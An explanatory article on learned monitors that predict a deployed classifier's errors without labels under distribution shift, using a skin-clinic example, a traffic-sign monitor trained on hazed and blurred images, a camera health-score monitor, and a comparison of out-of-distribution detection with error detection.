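# Learned monitors that predict when a deployed model is wrong, without labels and under distribution shift

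## What a learned monitor is and how it is trained without deployment labels

A learned monitor is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely another model's outputs are to be wrong. That other model, the deployed model, is already in use, and its users usually have no correct answers to check it against. Engineers have built learned monitors for road-sign readers, hospital prediction models, robots and language models. For most of these monitors, they deliberately corrupt data whose correct answers are known, count the deployed model's mistakes on that data, and train the monitor to predict those mistakes.

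Suppose a skin clinic uses a classifier that takes a photograph of a mole and outputs "refer" or "send home". Only referred patients get a biopsy, which shows some weeks later whether the classifier was right, so the clinic may never learn that a patient it sent home had a melanoma. In March the clinic buys a new camera. By April it has thousands of new photographs but almost no new biopsy results, so the staff can't directly tell whether the classifier still works as well as it did in February.

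The clinic is a made-up example, but real labels are also often slow or laborious to get. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, work with a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so the correct answer may not be known for two weeks. Other medical labels need a clinician's time. For self-driving cars and similar machines, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that engineers have to record every frame and label it long after the machine has acted on it.

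### Risk, and why it needs labels

Write X for an input (a photograph), f for the deployed model, f(X) for its output and Y for the label, meaning the correct answer. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right output and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of the model, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define it, is the expected loss:

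R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The E stands for the average over the data the model currently receives. With 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. (Safety engineers use the same word for the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a different quantity.)

With labels, R is easy to estimate. If the clinic took biopsies from 400 recent patients, regardless of the classifier's output, and the classifier was wrong on 32 of them, the estimate is 32/400, or 8%. Without labels, we can't compute this average, because every term in the sum needs its own Y. The few labels that do arrive are of limited help because they come only from patients whom the classifier referred, so they include no missed melanomas.

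It helps to rewrite the risk. Let r(x) be the chance that the output for one particular input x is wrong. Then, with 0-1 loss,

R(f) = E[r(X)], where r(x) = P(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x)

Unlabelled photographs show which inputs now arrive and how often, but they contain no direct information about r. To estimate R without new labels, a learned monitor gets r from older, labelled data. A monitor that estimates r(x) for each input is called an error estimator.

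### Three ways the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels moves. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, sets out the two ways to factor that distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

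In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The clinic's new camera gives every photograph a warmer tint, but a doctor would still give each photograph the same diagnosis. In label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays the same. A newspaper campaign brings in many worried people with harmless moles, and melanomas fall from one case in ten to one in fifty, but melanomas look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer, P(Y|X), changes. Dermatologists lower the size at which a mole warrants a biopsy, so a photograph whose correct label was "send home" in February should be labeled "refer" in March.

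Only labelled data can reveal pure concept shift, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, because the photographs and the classifier's outputs look the same as before. Real shifts are seldom pure. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of diagnosis, a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

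Plenty of shifts do no damage. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's illustrations, two classes form round clouds of points with centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. A boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies about 2.3% of either cloud, so the error rate is 2.3% before the shift and 2.3% after it. An alarm here would waste everyone's time. A shift is harmful when it raises the risk beyond a stated tolerance ε:

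R(after) > R(before) + ε

If the clinic's error rate was 8% and it will tolerate three more points, the shift becomes harmful at 11%. The clinic chooses the three-point margin rather than deriving it from a statistic.

### The four-step recipe

In the clinic, the usual way of building a monitor would go like this.

1. Take labelled data. The clinic has 2,000 archived photographs with biopsy results.
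2. Corrupt them in ways that leave the correct answer known. A technician blurs, darkens and tints each photograph, using four severities of each corruption (the severity is a number that sets its strength). A blurred photograph of a melanoma is still a photograph of a melanoma, so the biopsy result carries over. With the originals, that makes 13 versions of each photograph and 26,000 cases.
3. Run the deployed model, unaltered, on all 26,000 and record where it is wrong.
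4. Train a second model to predict those errors from things that will also be available in use: the photograph itself, the classifier's output and confidence, or summary statistics such as the average brightness of a day's photographs.

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) follows nearly this procedure for a road-sign classifier. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) had earlier posed the problem for whole datasets. Its task, called AutoEval, is to predict a trained classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled set of images. Both methods use labels before deployment, and the monitor then runs alongside the deployed model without them.

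The monitor has an easier job than the deployed model, so it can spot mistakes that the deployed model cannot avoid. For example, it can tell that a photograph is too blurred for the classifier without telling whether the mole in it is malignant. It also doesn't have to identify the cause of the problem. Vardal and colleagues argue that rain, fog and dirt matter only through their combined effect on the image.

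The clinic could instead use the corrupted photographs to improve the classifier, and it probably should if it can. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that anyone able to collect novel inputs for training a detector will usually want to train the model on them, and then they are no longer novel. But retraining seldom removes every error, and someone who bought the model from another developer may be unable to retrain it. After retraining, the clinic must also return to step 3, because the recorded errors are those of the old classifier.

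Most of the difficulty is in step 2. A severe enough corruption turns the photograph black, so its original label no longer describes what it shows. Candidate corruptions are easy to list for images, but for tables of patient data, Vardal and colleagues expect choosing them to be one of the main challenges. For text and code, builders often corrupt the output rather than the input. They swap a name in a correct summary or add a bug to a working program, and can then label the result as wrong because they introduced the error themselves.

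### One input, a batch or a stream

Some monitors assess single inputs, and others assess batches. An error estimator scores one photograph, so the clinic can send that photograph to a doctor. A batch monitor takes a set of photographs, such as a week's worth, and returns one number or one verdict for the whole set. It may correctly put the week's error rate at 10% without identifying which patients got the wrong answer. Averaging good single-input estimates also gives a batch estimate. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) treats estimating accuracy and finding the individual misclassified inputs as separate tasks, and calls the second more challenging.

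A stream monitor updates its assessment as cases arrive, so the chance that it has given a false alarm can grow over time. Suppose the clinic runs a test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore bound the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, but their method uses some true labels. Methods that use none can offer a similar guarantee only under assumptions about the deployed model's calibration (whether its stated probabilities match actual frequencies). In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe those assumptions as difficult to validate.

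### The model's shift and the monitor's shift

The model's shift is the difference between the deployed model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it is the reason to have a monitor. It is easy to confuse with the monitor's shift, which is the difference between the corruptions used to train the monitor and the changes that occur in deployment. The monitor may fail because of this second shift.

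If the clinic's new camera only blurs the photographs, there is a model's shift but hardly any monitor's shift, because the monitor was trained on the technician's blurred photographs. If the camera instead has a ring flash that leaves a white spot of glare in the middle of each mole, the photographs differ from both the classifier's training photographs and the technician's corrupted ones, none of which had glare. The new photographs are still sharp, bright and true in colour, so the monitor may well score them as safe while the classifier repeatedly misclassifies them.

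The 2024 survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* stresses that AutoEval depends heavily on the synthetic datasets used to train it. Vardal and colleagues leave it to future work to make their corruptions reflect real operating conditions. The National Academies point out that detectors of novel and out-of-domain inputs are valid only if the training data vary in every important way that the new inputs will, which nobody can check before deployment. The corruptions used to train a monitor tend to have the same gaps as the classifier's training data, because a change nobody foresaw is missing from both.

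### Simpler alternatives

A learned monitor is worth using only if it improves on simpler tools, such as a confidence threshold. Most neural-network classifiers use a function called softmax to turn their internal scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these numbers serves as the model's confidence. The clinic could send every photograph with a confidence below 0.9 to a doctor, which would take almost no extra computation. However, softmax only rescales scores, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that it often yields overconfident predictions, so the threshold can miss a wrong "send home" with a confidence of 0.99.

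The other is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple OOD detector for cameras on landing aircraft. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and flags the image if any measurement falls outside the range learned from the training images. Such a detector needs no record of the deployed model's errors, but the model can be right about an unusual image and wrong about a familiar one. Dario and colleagues call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors. Such proxies are still common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that engineers watch for drift in the inputs and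 predictions because labels are so often missing.

### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Testing any of these tools requires counting its results against held-out labels. Suppose the clinic tests its monitor on 1,000 photographs with known answers. The classifier got 100 of them wrong, and for now the clinic treats every wrong output as unsafe.

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
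| Monitor flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Monitor does not flag | 20 (misses) | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A miss is an unsafe output that the monitor does not flag or, for a batch or stream monitor, a harmful shift that it does not flag. The miss rate here is 20/100, or 20%. A false alarm is a warning given when the deployed model is performing acceptably, and the false-alarm rate is 90/900, or 10%. The monitor's own accuracy is a poor guide because it is 89%, while a monitor that never flagged anything would score 90%.

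The doctor who receives the flagged photographs cares about what share of the flags mark real errors. Here, 80 of the 170 flags do, or 47%. If the classifier improved until only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, a monitor with the same two rates would raise about 107 flags, of which only 8 would be real errors, so the doctor would mostly be reviewing false alarms even though the monitor's rates are good.

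Most monitors output a score, and the clinic decides how high a score triggers a flag. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes how well the score works without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random wrong output scores above a random right one. Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high even when a threshold chosen on the technician's corrupted photographs is far too lax or too strict for the new camera.

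### Wrong is not the same as unsafe

The table counts all 100 errors alike, so the monitor's miss rate is 20% whichever 20 errors it misses. Suppose 30 of the errors are melanomas that the classifier failed to refer and 70 are harmless moles that it referred. If all 20 misses are harmless moles, the monitor has caught every dangerous error, but if all 20 are melanomas, it has caught 10 of the 30.

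Ferreira and colleagues point out that a car that misses a pedestrian may kill someone, while one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may not change course at all. The same error can also be harmless at one speed and distance and dangerous at another. A monitor therefore needs to use the operating context as well as the model's output, as *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) argues. For some models, someone also has to decide how large an error counts as wrong. A network that predicts a steering angle, for example, is always off by some fraction of a degree.

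That line comes from a safety analysis of the whole system, including the car, its brakes and the classifier. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and work back to what the model must achieve. Vardal and colleagues turn the result into performance bands. In one example, accuracy above 90% means normal operation and accuracy below 20% means an emergency stop. If the line is in the wrong place, the monitor will miss more dangerous outputs or give more needless warnings. People who get too many needless warnings may start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

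## A traffic-sign monitor trained on blurred and hazy images

In June 2024, Vardal and colleagues at the universities of York and Oxford published a monitor for a classifier that reads speed-limit signs. It is probably the simplest working example of a monitor trained on deliberately corrupted data, since it uses two types of corruption and one public set of photographs, and takes only the image as input. It scored 92% in its test, but that figure is not straightforward to interpret.

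The deployed model came from earlier work at York. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained six sign classifiers to study how accuracy falls as conditions get worse. Vardal and colleagues used one of the two best, a convolutional neural network with 98.4% accuracy on clean photographs. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel image and picks one of seven speed limits between 30 and 120 km/h.

### The seven steps

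Step 1 is to decide what may go wrong on the road and write it as a formula. Vardal and colleagues chose fog and heavy rain, and imitated them with haze and blur. The haze formula, which comes from *DeepCert*, mixes every pixel x with a fixed haze colour C:

x' = (1 − ε)x + εC

The severity ε runs from 0 to 1, and the formula applies separately to the red, green and blue values. Suppose the haze is white (C = 1) and a sign has dark digits with a value of 0.1 on a background of 0.9. At ε = 0.8 the digits become 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.82 and the background becomes 0.98, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16. Haze multiplies every difference between pixels by 1 − ε, so at ε = 1 only the haze colour is left.

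Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

x'(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l)

The sum runs over a small square centred on pixel (i, j). The weights α follow a Gaussian curve of width ε, centred on that pixel, and add up to 1. A large ε blends the dark digits into the pale background but changes large plain areas very little. Blur therefore mostly destroys fine detail, which is most of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 in an image 32 pixels wide.

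In step 2, the engineers apply the formulas to labelled photographs. Vardal and colleagues used the classifier's own test set, 4,110 photographs that it had not trained on. The classifier would have made too few mistakes on its training photographs. They started with severities of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for both corruptions, checked the results for unrealistic images, and then scaled the haze levels down to a maximum of 0.8 and the blur levels to a maximum of 0.6. Combining five levels of haze with five of blur gives 25 versions of the whole set, including the untouched originals, for a total of 102,750 images.

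Step 3 is to run the classifier on each of the 25 datasets and record its accuracy. Step 4 is to turn each accuracy into a safety label. Fifteen datasets had an accuracy of at least 70%, seven fell between 40% and 70%, and three were below 40%. (The paper's text misprints the last band as "accuracy ≥ 40%", but the caption of the accuracy chart is correct.) The chart marks the bands green, amber and red. In a car they might mean normal driving, restricted driving and an emergency stop, so we can call them "normal", "restricted" and "stop".

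The last three steps are ordinary machine learning. Vardal and colleagues pooled the images that shared a label, shuffled them, and put 80% into a training set of 82,200 images and 20% into a test set of 20,550 (step 5). They trained a second convolutional network, without much tuning, to predict the label from the image (step 6). They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set (step 7). The network labeled 92% of the images correctly.

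### What the 92% means

Fifteen of the 25 equally sized datasets are labelled "normal", so a monitor that always predicted "normal" would score 60%. The trained monitor clearly does better, at 92%, but it still gets about 1,640 of the 20,550 test images wrong. Only about 2,470 of the test images are labelled "stop", so a monitor with 92% accuracy could miss none of them or as many as two-thirds. Vardal and colleagues also print a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones, whose "stop" row matters more for safety than the overall accuracy.

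A bigger difficulty is that each label describes a whole dataset, while the monitor is scored on individual images. If the classifier is 75% accurate on some combination of haze and blur, it misreads about 1,030 of the 4,110 signs, but those images are still labeled "normal". A monitor that answers "normal" for all of them is scored as correct each time. Likewise, in a dataset with 35% accuracy, about 1,440 correctly read signs are labeled "stop".

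The label therefore depends only on the levels of haze and blur. The classifier's mistakes determine where the borders run on the five-by-five grid, and the monitor then only has to judge how hazy and how blurred an image is. Nothing in its training would lead it to rank a misread sign above a correctly read one in the same haze, so it is in effect a gauge of viewing conditions calibrated to one classifier, rather than an error estimator. The levels are also far apart, so the test contains no images close to a border, which would be the hardest to place.

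Choosing a safe speed in fog requires an estimate of how reliable sign reading is under current conditions. Labels for single outputs can be misleading for this purpose. Paterson, Wu and colleagues found that both of their best classifiers read a completely hazed image, a plain block of colour, as a 50 km/h sign. If every image were hazed this way, the classifiers would be correct on all 750 photographs of 50 km/h signs, for an overall accuracy of 18%, even though no sign was visible. Labelling each output would mark those 750 readings as fine, while labelling the dataset would mark all of them as dangerous. But deciding whether to speed up after the classifier reads "120" requires an estimate for that one reading, which this monitor doesn't provide.

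The split between training and test images probably inflates the score as well. As Vardal and colleagues describe it, the shuffle ignored which photograph each image came from. Every photograph has 25 versions, and each version had an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The chance that none of a test image's 24 other versions landed there is 0.2²⁴, which is practically zero. The monitor could therefore learn what a particular photograph looks like in several degrees of haze and assess a new version by comparison, which it could not do with a sign that was absent from the training set.

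Even the 4,110 original photographs are less varied than they might seem, because they show only 137 physical signs. They come from *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011), which kept exactly 30 images of each sign, taken from a car as it drove past.

The usual remedy is to split by object. Stallkamp and colleagues did so themselves, keeping all the images of one sign on the same side of the split. Dario and colleagues divided their landing images by runway, with 22 for training and 5 for validation, because images of the same runway are too similar. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of discarded data-centre hardware, a random split left 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, while a split by groups of near-duplicates left none. For the sign monitor, it would be enough to set aside every version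 of every photograph of about 27 of the 137 signs. How far the 92% would drop is unknown, but the drop might be small because haze looks much the same on any sign.

### Where to put the thresholds

The 70% and 40% thresholds determine what the monitor learns. Under the method, they are supposed to come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, and it is hard to imagine an analysis that would allow three misread signs in ten as normal. The National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* quotes Pappas, who chaired a study on safe machine learning, as saying at a webinar that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". The figures aren't directly comparable, since a car sees each sign many times as it passes and may also have a map, which is a reason to work out what the car needs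 from a single reading before choosing a threshold.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure to set a threshold on, because it counts all misreadings equally. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives confusing 30 and 60 mph signs as an example of an error that can lead to unsafe driving. Reading 30 as 120 near a school is more dangerous than reading 120 as 100 on an empty motorway. A threshold on the share of readings that are too high would reflect the danger more closely. It would also reveal differences between signs that an average hides. In the *DeepCert* experiments, haze reduced the classifiers' accuracy on all signs except 50 km/h signs, where it had little effect for the reason given above.

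Vardal and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how the choice of borders affects misses and false warnings. The borders are also coarse. With only five levels per corruption, the experiment can't show where between two haze levels accuracy drops below 70%. *DeepCert* uses a finer search. For each photograph, it tests the classifier at the midpoint of the severity range from 0 to 1, keeps the half in which the answer goes from right to wrong, and repeats until the interval is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine halvings. The search could overlook a misreading at low severity if the classifier reads the photograph correctly again at a higher one, so Paterson, Wu and colleagues checked it against formal verification, which proves that no misreading occurs below a given level. The two methods agreed every time for two small networks and 30 photographs.

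Any set of borders is specific to one classifier. The other leading *DeepCert* model was slightly more accurate on clean images, at 98.8%, but less accurate once the haze level passed about 0.7.

Using video would remove some of the monitor's false warnings. Vardal and colleagues treated each image separately, and they suggest that a later version could wait for several high-risk images before it warns. If the monitor gave a false alarm on 8% of frames, and frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about 0.05% of the time. The camera behind the German benchmark records 25 frames a second, so three frames take 0.12 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than two metres. The real reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because successive frames of the same sign are far from independent. Waiting for three alarms also makes the monitor more likely to miss a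 real problem.

### Corruptions the monitor has never seen

The test images had the same two corruptions as the training images, at the same severities, so the monitor faced almost no distribution shift. The 92% therefore can't be used to predict its accuracy under glare, with dirt on the lens, on foreign signs, or at night, since Stallkamp and colleagues recorded all their video in daytime. It may not even apply to real fog, which thickens with distance, or to a raindrop on the lens, which blurs one patch of the image that may or may not cover the digits. Vardal and colleagues treated every pixel alike for simplicity, but they mention that one could blur the centre of an image and haze its edges, and they name uneven degradation as something to study next.

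*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), published five years earlier, describes a more widely tested monitor, which raises an alarm when a detector overlooks a sign. The monitor was trained only on Belgian street scenes, then evaluated on other Belgian scenes and on 442 German ones, with rain and fog added to the test images by software.

The York group doesn't seem to have published a second test of its own monitor. The 2025 papers in White Rose Research Online's *Items where authors include "Habli, Ibrahim"*, which lists work by one of the monitor's developers, include a case study on safety requirements for a car's perception system but no follow-up experiment. Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, do address the question in another field, with a monitor for a network that outlines surgical instruments in video from robotic operations. They corrupted the frames in six ways (two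 kinds of blur, noise, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression), then trained the monitor on five and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each corruption in turn.

The average AUROC on unseen corruptions was 0.814, compared with 0.827 for a monitor trained on all six corruptions and 0.753 for one trained only on clean frames. Training on some corruptions therefore helped with others, almost as much as training on all six. But the held-out corruptions were not very different from the ones used in training. Training on Gaussian blur prepares a monitor well for motion blur, and all six corruptions were synthetic. The test frames also came from only three operations. When Pham and colleagues accounted for this small number in their results on clean frames, the 95% interval for one AUROC ran from 0.69 to 0.99.

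Their monitor differs from the York one because they labelled the network's outputs. A frame counted as a failure if the network's outline overlapped too little with the true one. The monitor predicted these failures from 22 measurements, including the network's confidence, the shape of the outline and the sharpness of the frame. Among frames with equally severe corruption, its AUROC was still between 0.81 and 0.86. A monitor that only measured severity would do little better than guessing on that test, but this one may have succeeded partly by recognizing which of the six corruptions a frame had.

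The monitor ranked failures well, but that did not determine where to set the alarm threshold. Pham and colleagues chose one threshold that missed 10% of failures overall, and found that it missed 50.5% of failures at the mildest severity. Setting a separate threshold for each severity brought the miss rate to about 10% at every level, but raised the false-alarm rate at the mildest from 12.8% to 58.7%. It also requires knowing the severity, which is easy in an experiment and much harder in an operating theatre. A gauge like the York monitor might help there by selecting the threshold for a second monitor that looks for errors.

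### The monitor's place in a safety case

Vardal and colleagues designed their monitor to support a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular operating context. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note that standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. Their method, AMLAS, builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, from the hazards of the whole vehicle through the training data to deployment. A safety case is valid only while its assumptions are true. If it assumes that the classifier reads signs in clear daylight, fog can invalidate it even when the software hasn't changed.

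*Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, advises engineers to choose what to monitor by going through the safety case for assumptions that could become false during use, such as a minimum light level for a camera. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) had already made this part of a three-stage process. Developers first produce the component, its safety case and its monitors together. When a monitor later raises a "response trigger", people analyse how the change affects the safety case. If necessary, the developers then retrain the component, redo the affected parts of the safety argument and build new monitors.

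The sign monitor belongs to the first stage, and its warnings can trigger the second. A "stop" verdict can lead to an immediate response, such as handing over to a backup system, and later to an investigation by engineers into why it occurred. Picardi and colleagues don't expect to automate that investigation, because understanding why the monitor was there takes human judgement. The investigation may not lead to retraining. The operator can instead keep the car off foggy roads and narrow the safety case to match.

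Picardi and colleagues also propose checks for road signs that involve no corrupted images. One would use a moisture sensor to estimate the fog, then look up the classifier's expected accuracy. It would work even in fog that doesn't look like a uniform white haze, but it wouldn't detect grease on the lens. Another would use satellite navigation to reject a 30 mph reading on a British motorway, where such a sign is unlikely. Unlike the York monitor, this check can catch a single wrong output, in any weather, but only when the output is implausible for the location. A car could reasonably use both checks alongside the York monitor.

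The monitor is also a machine-learning component, so the safety case needs separate evidence for it. The main assumption is that bad conditions on the road look enough like uniform haze and blur for the monitor to work. To test that, the developers would have to photograph signs in real fog and rain, label the photos by hand, and compare the monitor's outputs with the classifier's actual accuracy.

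## Whether camera monitors detect poor images or wrong outputs

The York traffic-sign monitor measures viewing conditions, but one classifier's errors determine its warning threshold. A camera monitor can also work without using the deployed model. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) describes one for cameras in driver-assistance systems (ADAS), trained only on simulated damage to images. Such a monitor needs no retraining when a carmaker replaces the network that processes the images. But it may warn about images that the network handles well and miss the network's errors on clear ones.

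### A health score with hand-set weights

Aher took street images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and simulated twelve kinds of degradation: fog, rain, snow, low light, exposure errors, motion blur, defocus, glare, vignetting (darkened corners), sensor noise, JPEG compression and partial lens occlusion. Some images stayed clean, and the others got one or two degradations, each with a severity between 0 and 1.

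Some of these simulations are more realistic than the York group's uniform haze. The fog, for instance, thickens with distance:

I' = I·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βD)

I is the original pixel, A is the colour of the fog, D is the estimated distance to that part of the scene (scaled from 0 to 1), and β grows with severity. At β = 2, a car at D = 0.1 keeps 82% of its contrast, and a car at D = 0.9 keeps 17%.

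The monitor is a fairly small neural network that takes a single image and estimates the severity s of each degradation. A formula then combines the twelve estimates into a health score between 0 and 1:

H = ∏ (1 − s_i)^(w_i α_i)

The symbol ∏ means that the twelve terms are multiplied. Each degradation has its own weight w_i, and α_i is the weight of its group, such as weather or optics. Suppose the monitor finds only fog, at severity 0.3. Fog has an exponent of 1.30, so the score is 0.7^1.30, or 0.63. Lens occlusion has an exponent of 1.84, so the same severity gives 0.52. An image with both faults scores 0.63 × 0.52, or 0.33. Aher calls a score of at least 0.9 "healthy" and a score below 0.6 "critical", so the fog alone makes the camera "degraded", while the occlusion alone makes it "critical". Because the terms are multiplied, one severe fault can make the score low even if the rest of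 the image is fine.

Aher set the weights by hand, giving the largest to occlusion, glare and blur because they can quickly hide something important, and small ones to compression and vignetting because mild forms leave most of the scene visible. These are sensible guesses, but they are not based on any detector's measured errors. The training targets come from applying the same formula to the simulator's severity settings. Aher skipped step 3 of the four-step recipe, in which engineers run the deployed model and record where it is wrong. The monitor therefore learned to estimate those settings from the image and weight them as Aher did, and its training did not tie a score of 0.6 to any particular error rate.

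The same goes for the main accuracy figure. On degraded KITTI images, the monitor's score differed from the formula's by 0.064 on average. The monitor therefore matches the simulator well, but the healthy band of scores is only 0.1 wide, so an error of that size can easily put an image in the wrong band.

### Warnings with and without a detector failure

Aher did use a detector for testing. He ran YOLOv8, an off-the-shelf network that draws boxes around objects, on the same images while raising the severity of each degradation from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Aher counted the detector as failing once its average precision, a standard score for finding and locating objects, had dropped by 20% from its value on clean images. He counted the monitor as warning once the health score fell below 0.8.

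YOLOv8 failed in seven of the twelve modes, and the monitor warned before each of these failures. The average lead was 0.47 ± 0.25 severity units, ranging from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for compression. A lead in severity units is a lead in time only if the degradation builds up gradually, as it may when fog thickens over several minutes but not when a pothole blurs the next frame.

The monitor also warned in the other five modes, although YOLOv8 didn't fail in them even at full severity. With defocus blur, the detector's average precision tended to rise as the health score fell (correlation −0.91). Compression made YOLOv8 fail despite having the smallest exponent, while glare and defocus, which have two of the four largest, did not. A formula fitted to this detector's errors would have had quite different weights.

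The long lead for compression is also odd because the warning came when Aher's own formula would still give a healthy score. The severity scale ends at 1, so a lead of 0.9 means that the warning came at severity 0.1 or on the clean images, and at severity 0.1 the formula gives a health score of 0.92. Any monitor can get a longer lead by warning more readily, so we would need to know how often this one warns on clean images, which Aher does not report.

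It also makes the comparison with simpler tools hard to interpret. Three standard image-quality measures (BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE) gave no warning before YOLOv8 failed, and neither did YOLOv8's own confidence. An OOD detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of clean KITTI images warned 0.19 units ahead. But these results depend on the threshold for each tool, and YOLOv8's confidence would have given an earlier warning with a stricter threshold.

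Confidence had a correlation of 0.90 with the detector's average precision. Aher reports 0.95 for the health score, but only over the seven of the twelve modes in which YOLOv8 failed. The separate correlations average 0.83 for those seven modes and 0.68 for all twelve, so the 0.95 is not a simple average, and the health score's advantage over plain confidence is doubtful.

The only test on real bad weather used DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain and snow. Without further training, the monitor recognized the weather with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the separate classes) of 84.2%. This is decent evidence that simulated weather can prepare a monitor for real weather. However, Aher compared the monitor's output only with the type of weather, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor can predict a detector's errors. The DAWN photographs also had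 no true health scores, so the test can't show whether a score of 0.5 in real fog is too low or too high.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that warnings without a failure, like these five, are a general problem rather than a flaw in one set of weights. They distinguish inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data from inputs the model gets right, which they call the "model scope". The two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. In one of their examples, a network still recognizes a cat in a photograph brightened by a factor of four, which an ideal OOD detector would reject because it is unlike the training data. The same network misclassifies an ordinary, unaltered photograph of a frog, which the detector would accept.

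The set of out-of-distribution images also has no clear border. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a whole test set by factors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the network's accuracy was 94%, 80%, 55% and 38%. The choice of which factor makes the images "out of distribution" is rather arbitrary. It is usually much clearer whether an output is wrong, at least for classifiers, and engineers can check this on any labelled dataset.

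One study tested how well a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags every OOD image and no others, would catch a network's errors. The researchers could simulate this detector because they knew which images were OOD. They combined three ordinary image datasets with nine OOD sets each (three with new classes, three with corruptions and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool the network) and ran two networks on each combination, for 54 tests in all. New classes should suit the detector best, since a network can't correctly label a class that isn't among its possible outputs. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. It missed more with corruptions and attacks, and it also rejected many correct outputs.

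The 7% probably understates the problem, because test sets like these contain many OOD images. Suppose a classifier with 94% accuracy is tested on 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 images of new classes. It gets 600 of the first group wrong and all 10,000 of the second, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 images of new classes, the same detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%.

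Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors on the 54 tests and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on finding OOD images or on finding errors. For example, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at catching OOD images. A buyer who chose a monitor by its published OOD results could therefore get one that is worse at catching errors. Many monitors learn what "normal" looks like from the deployed model's training data, which includes a few images that the model gets wrong (127 out of 50,000 in one case). The researchers found that simply leaving those images out raised the average share of errors caught by Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

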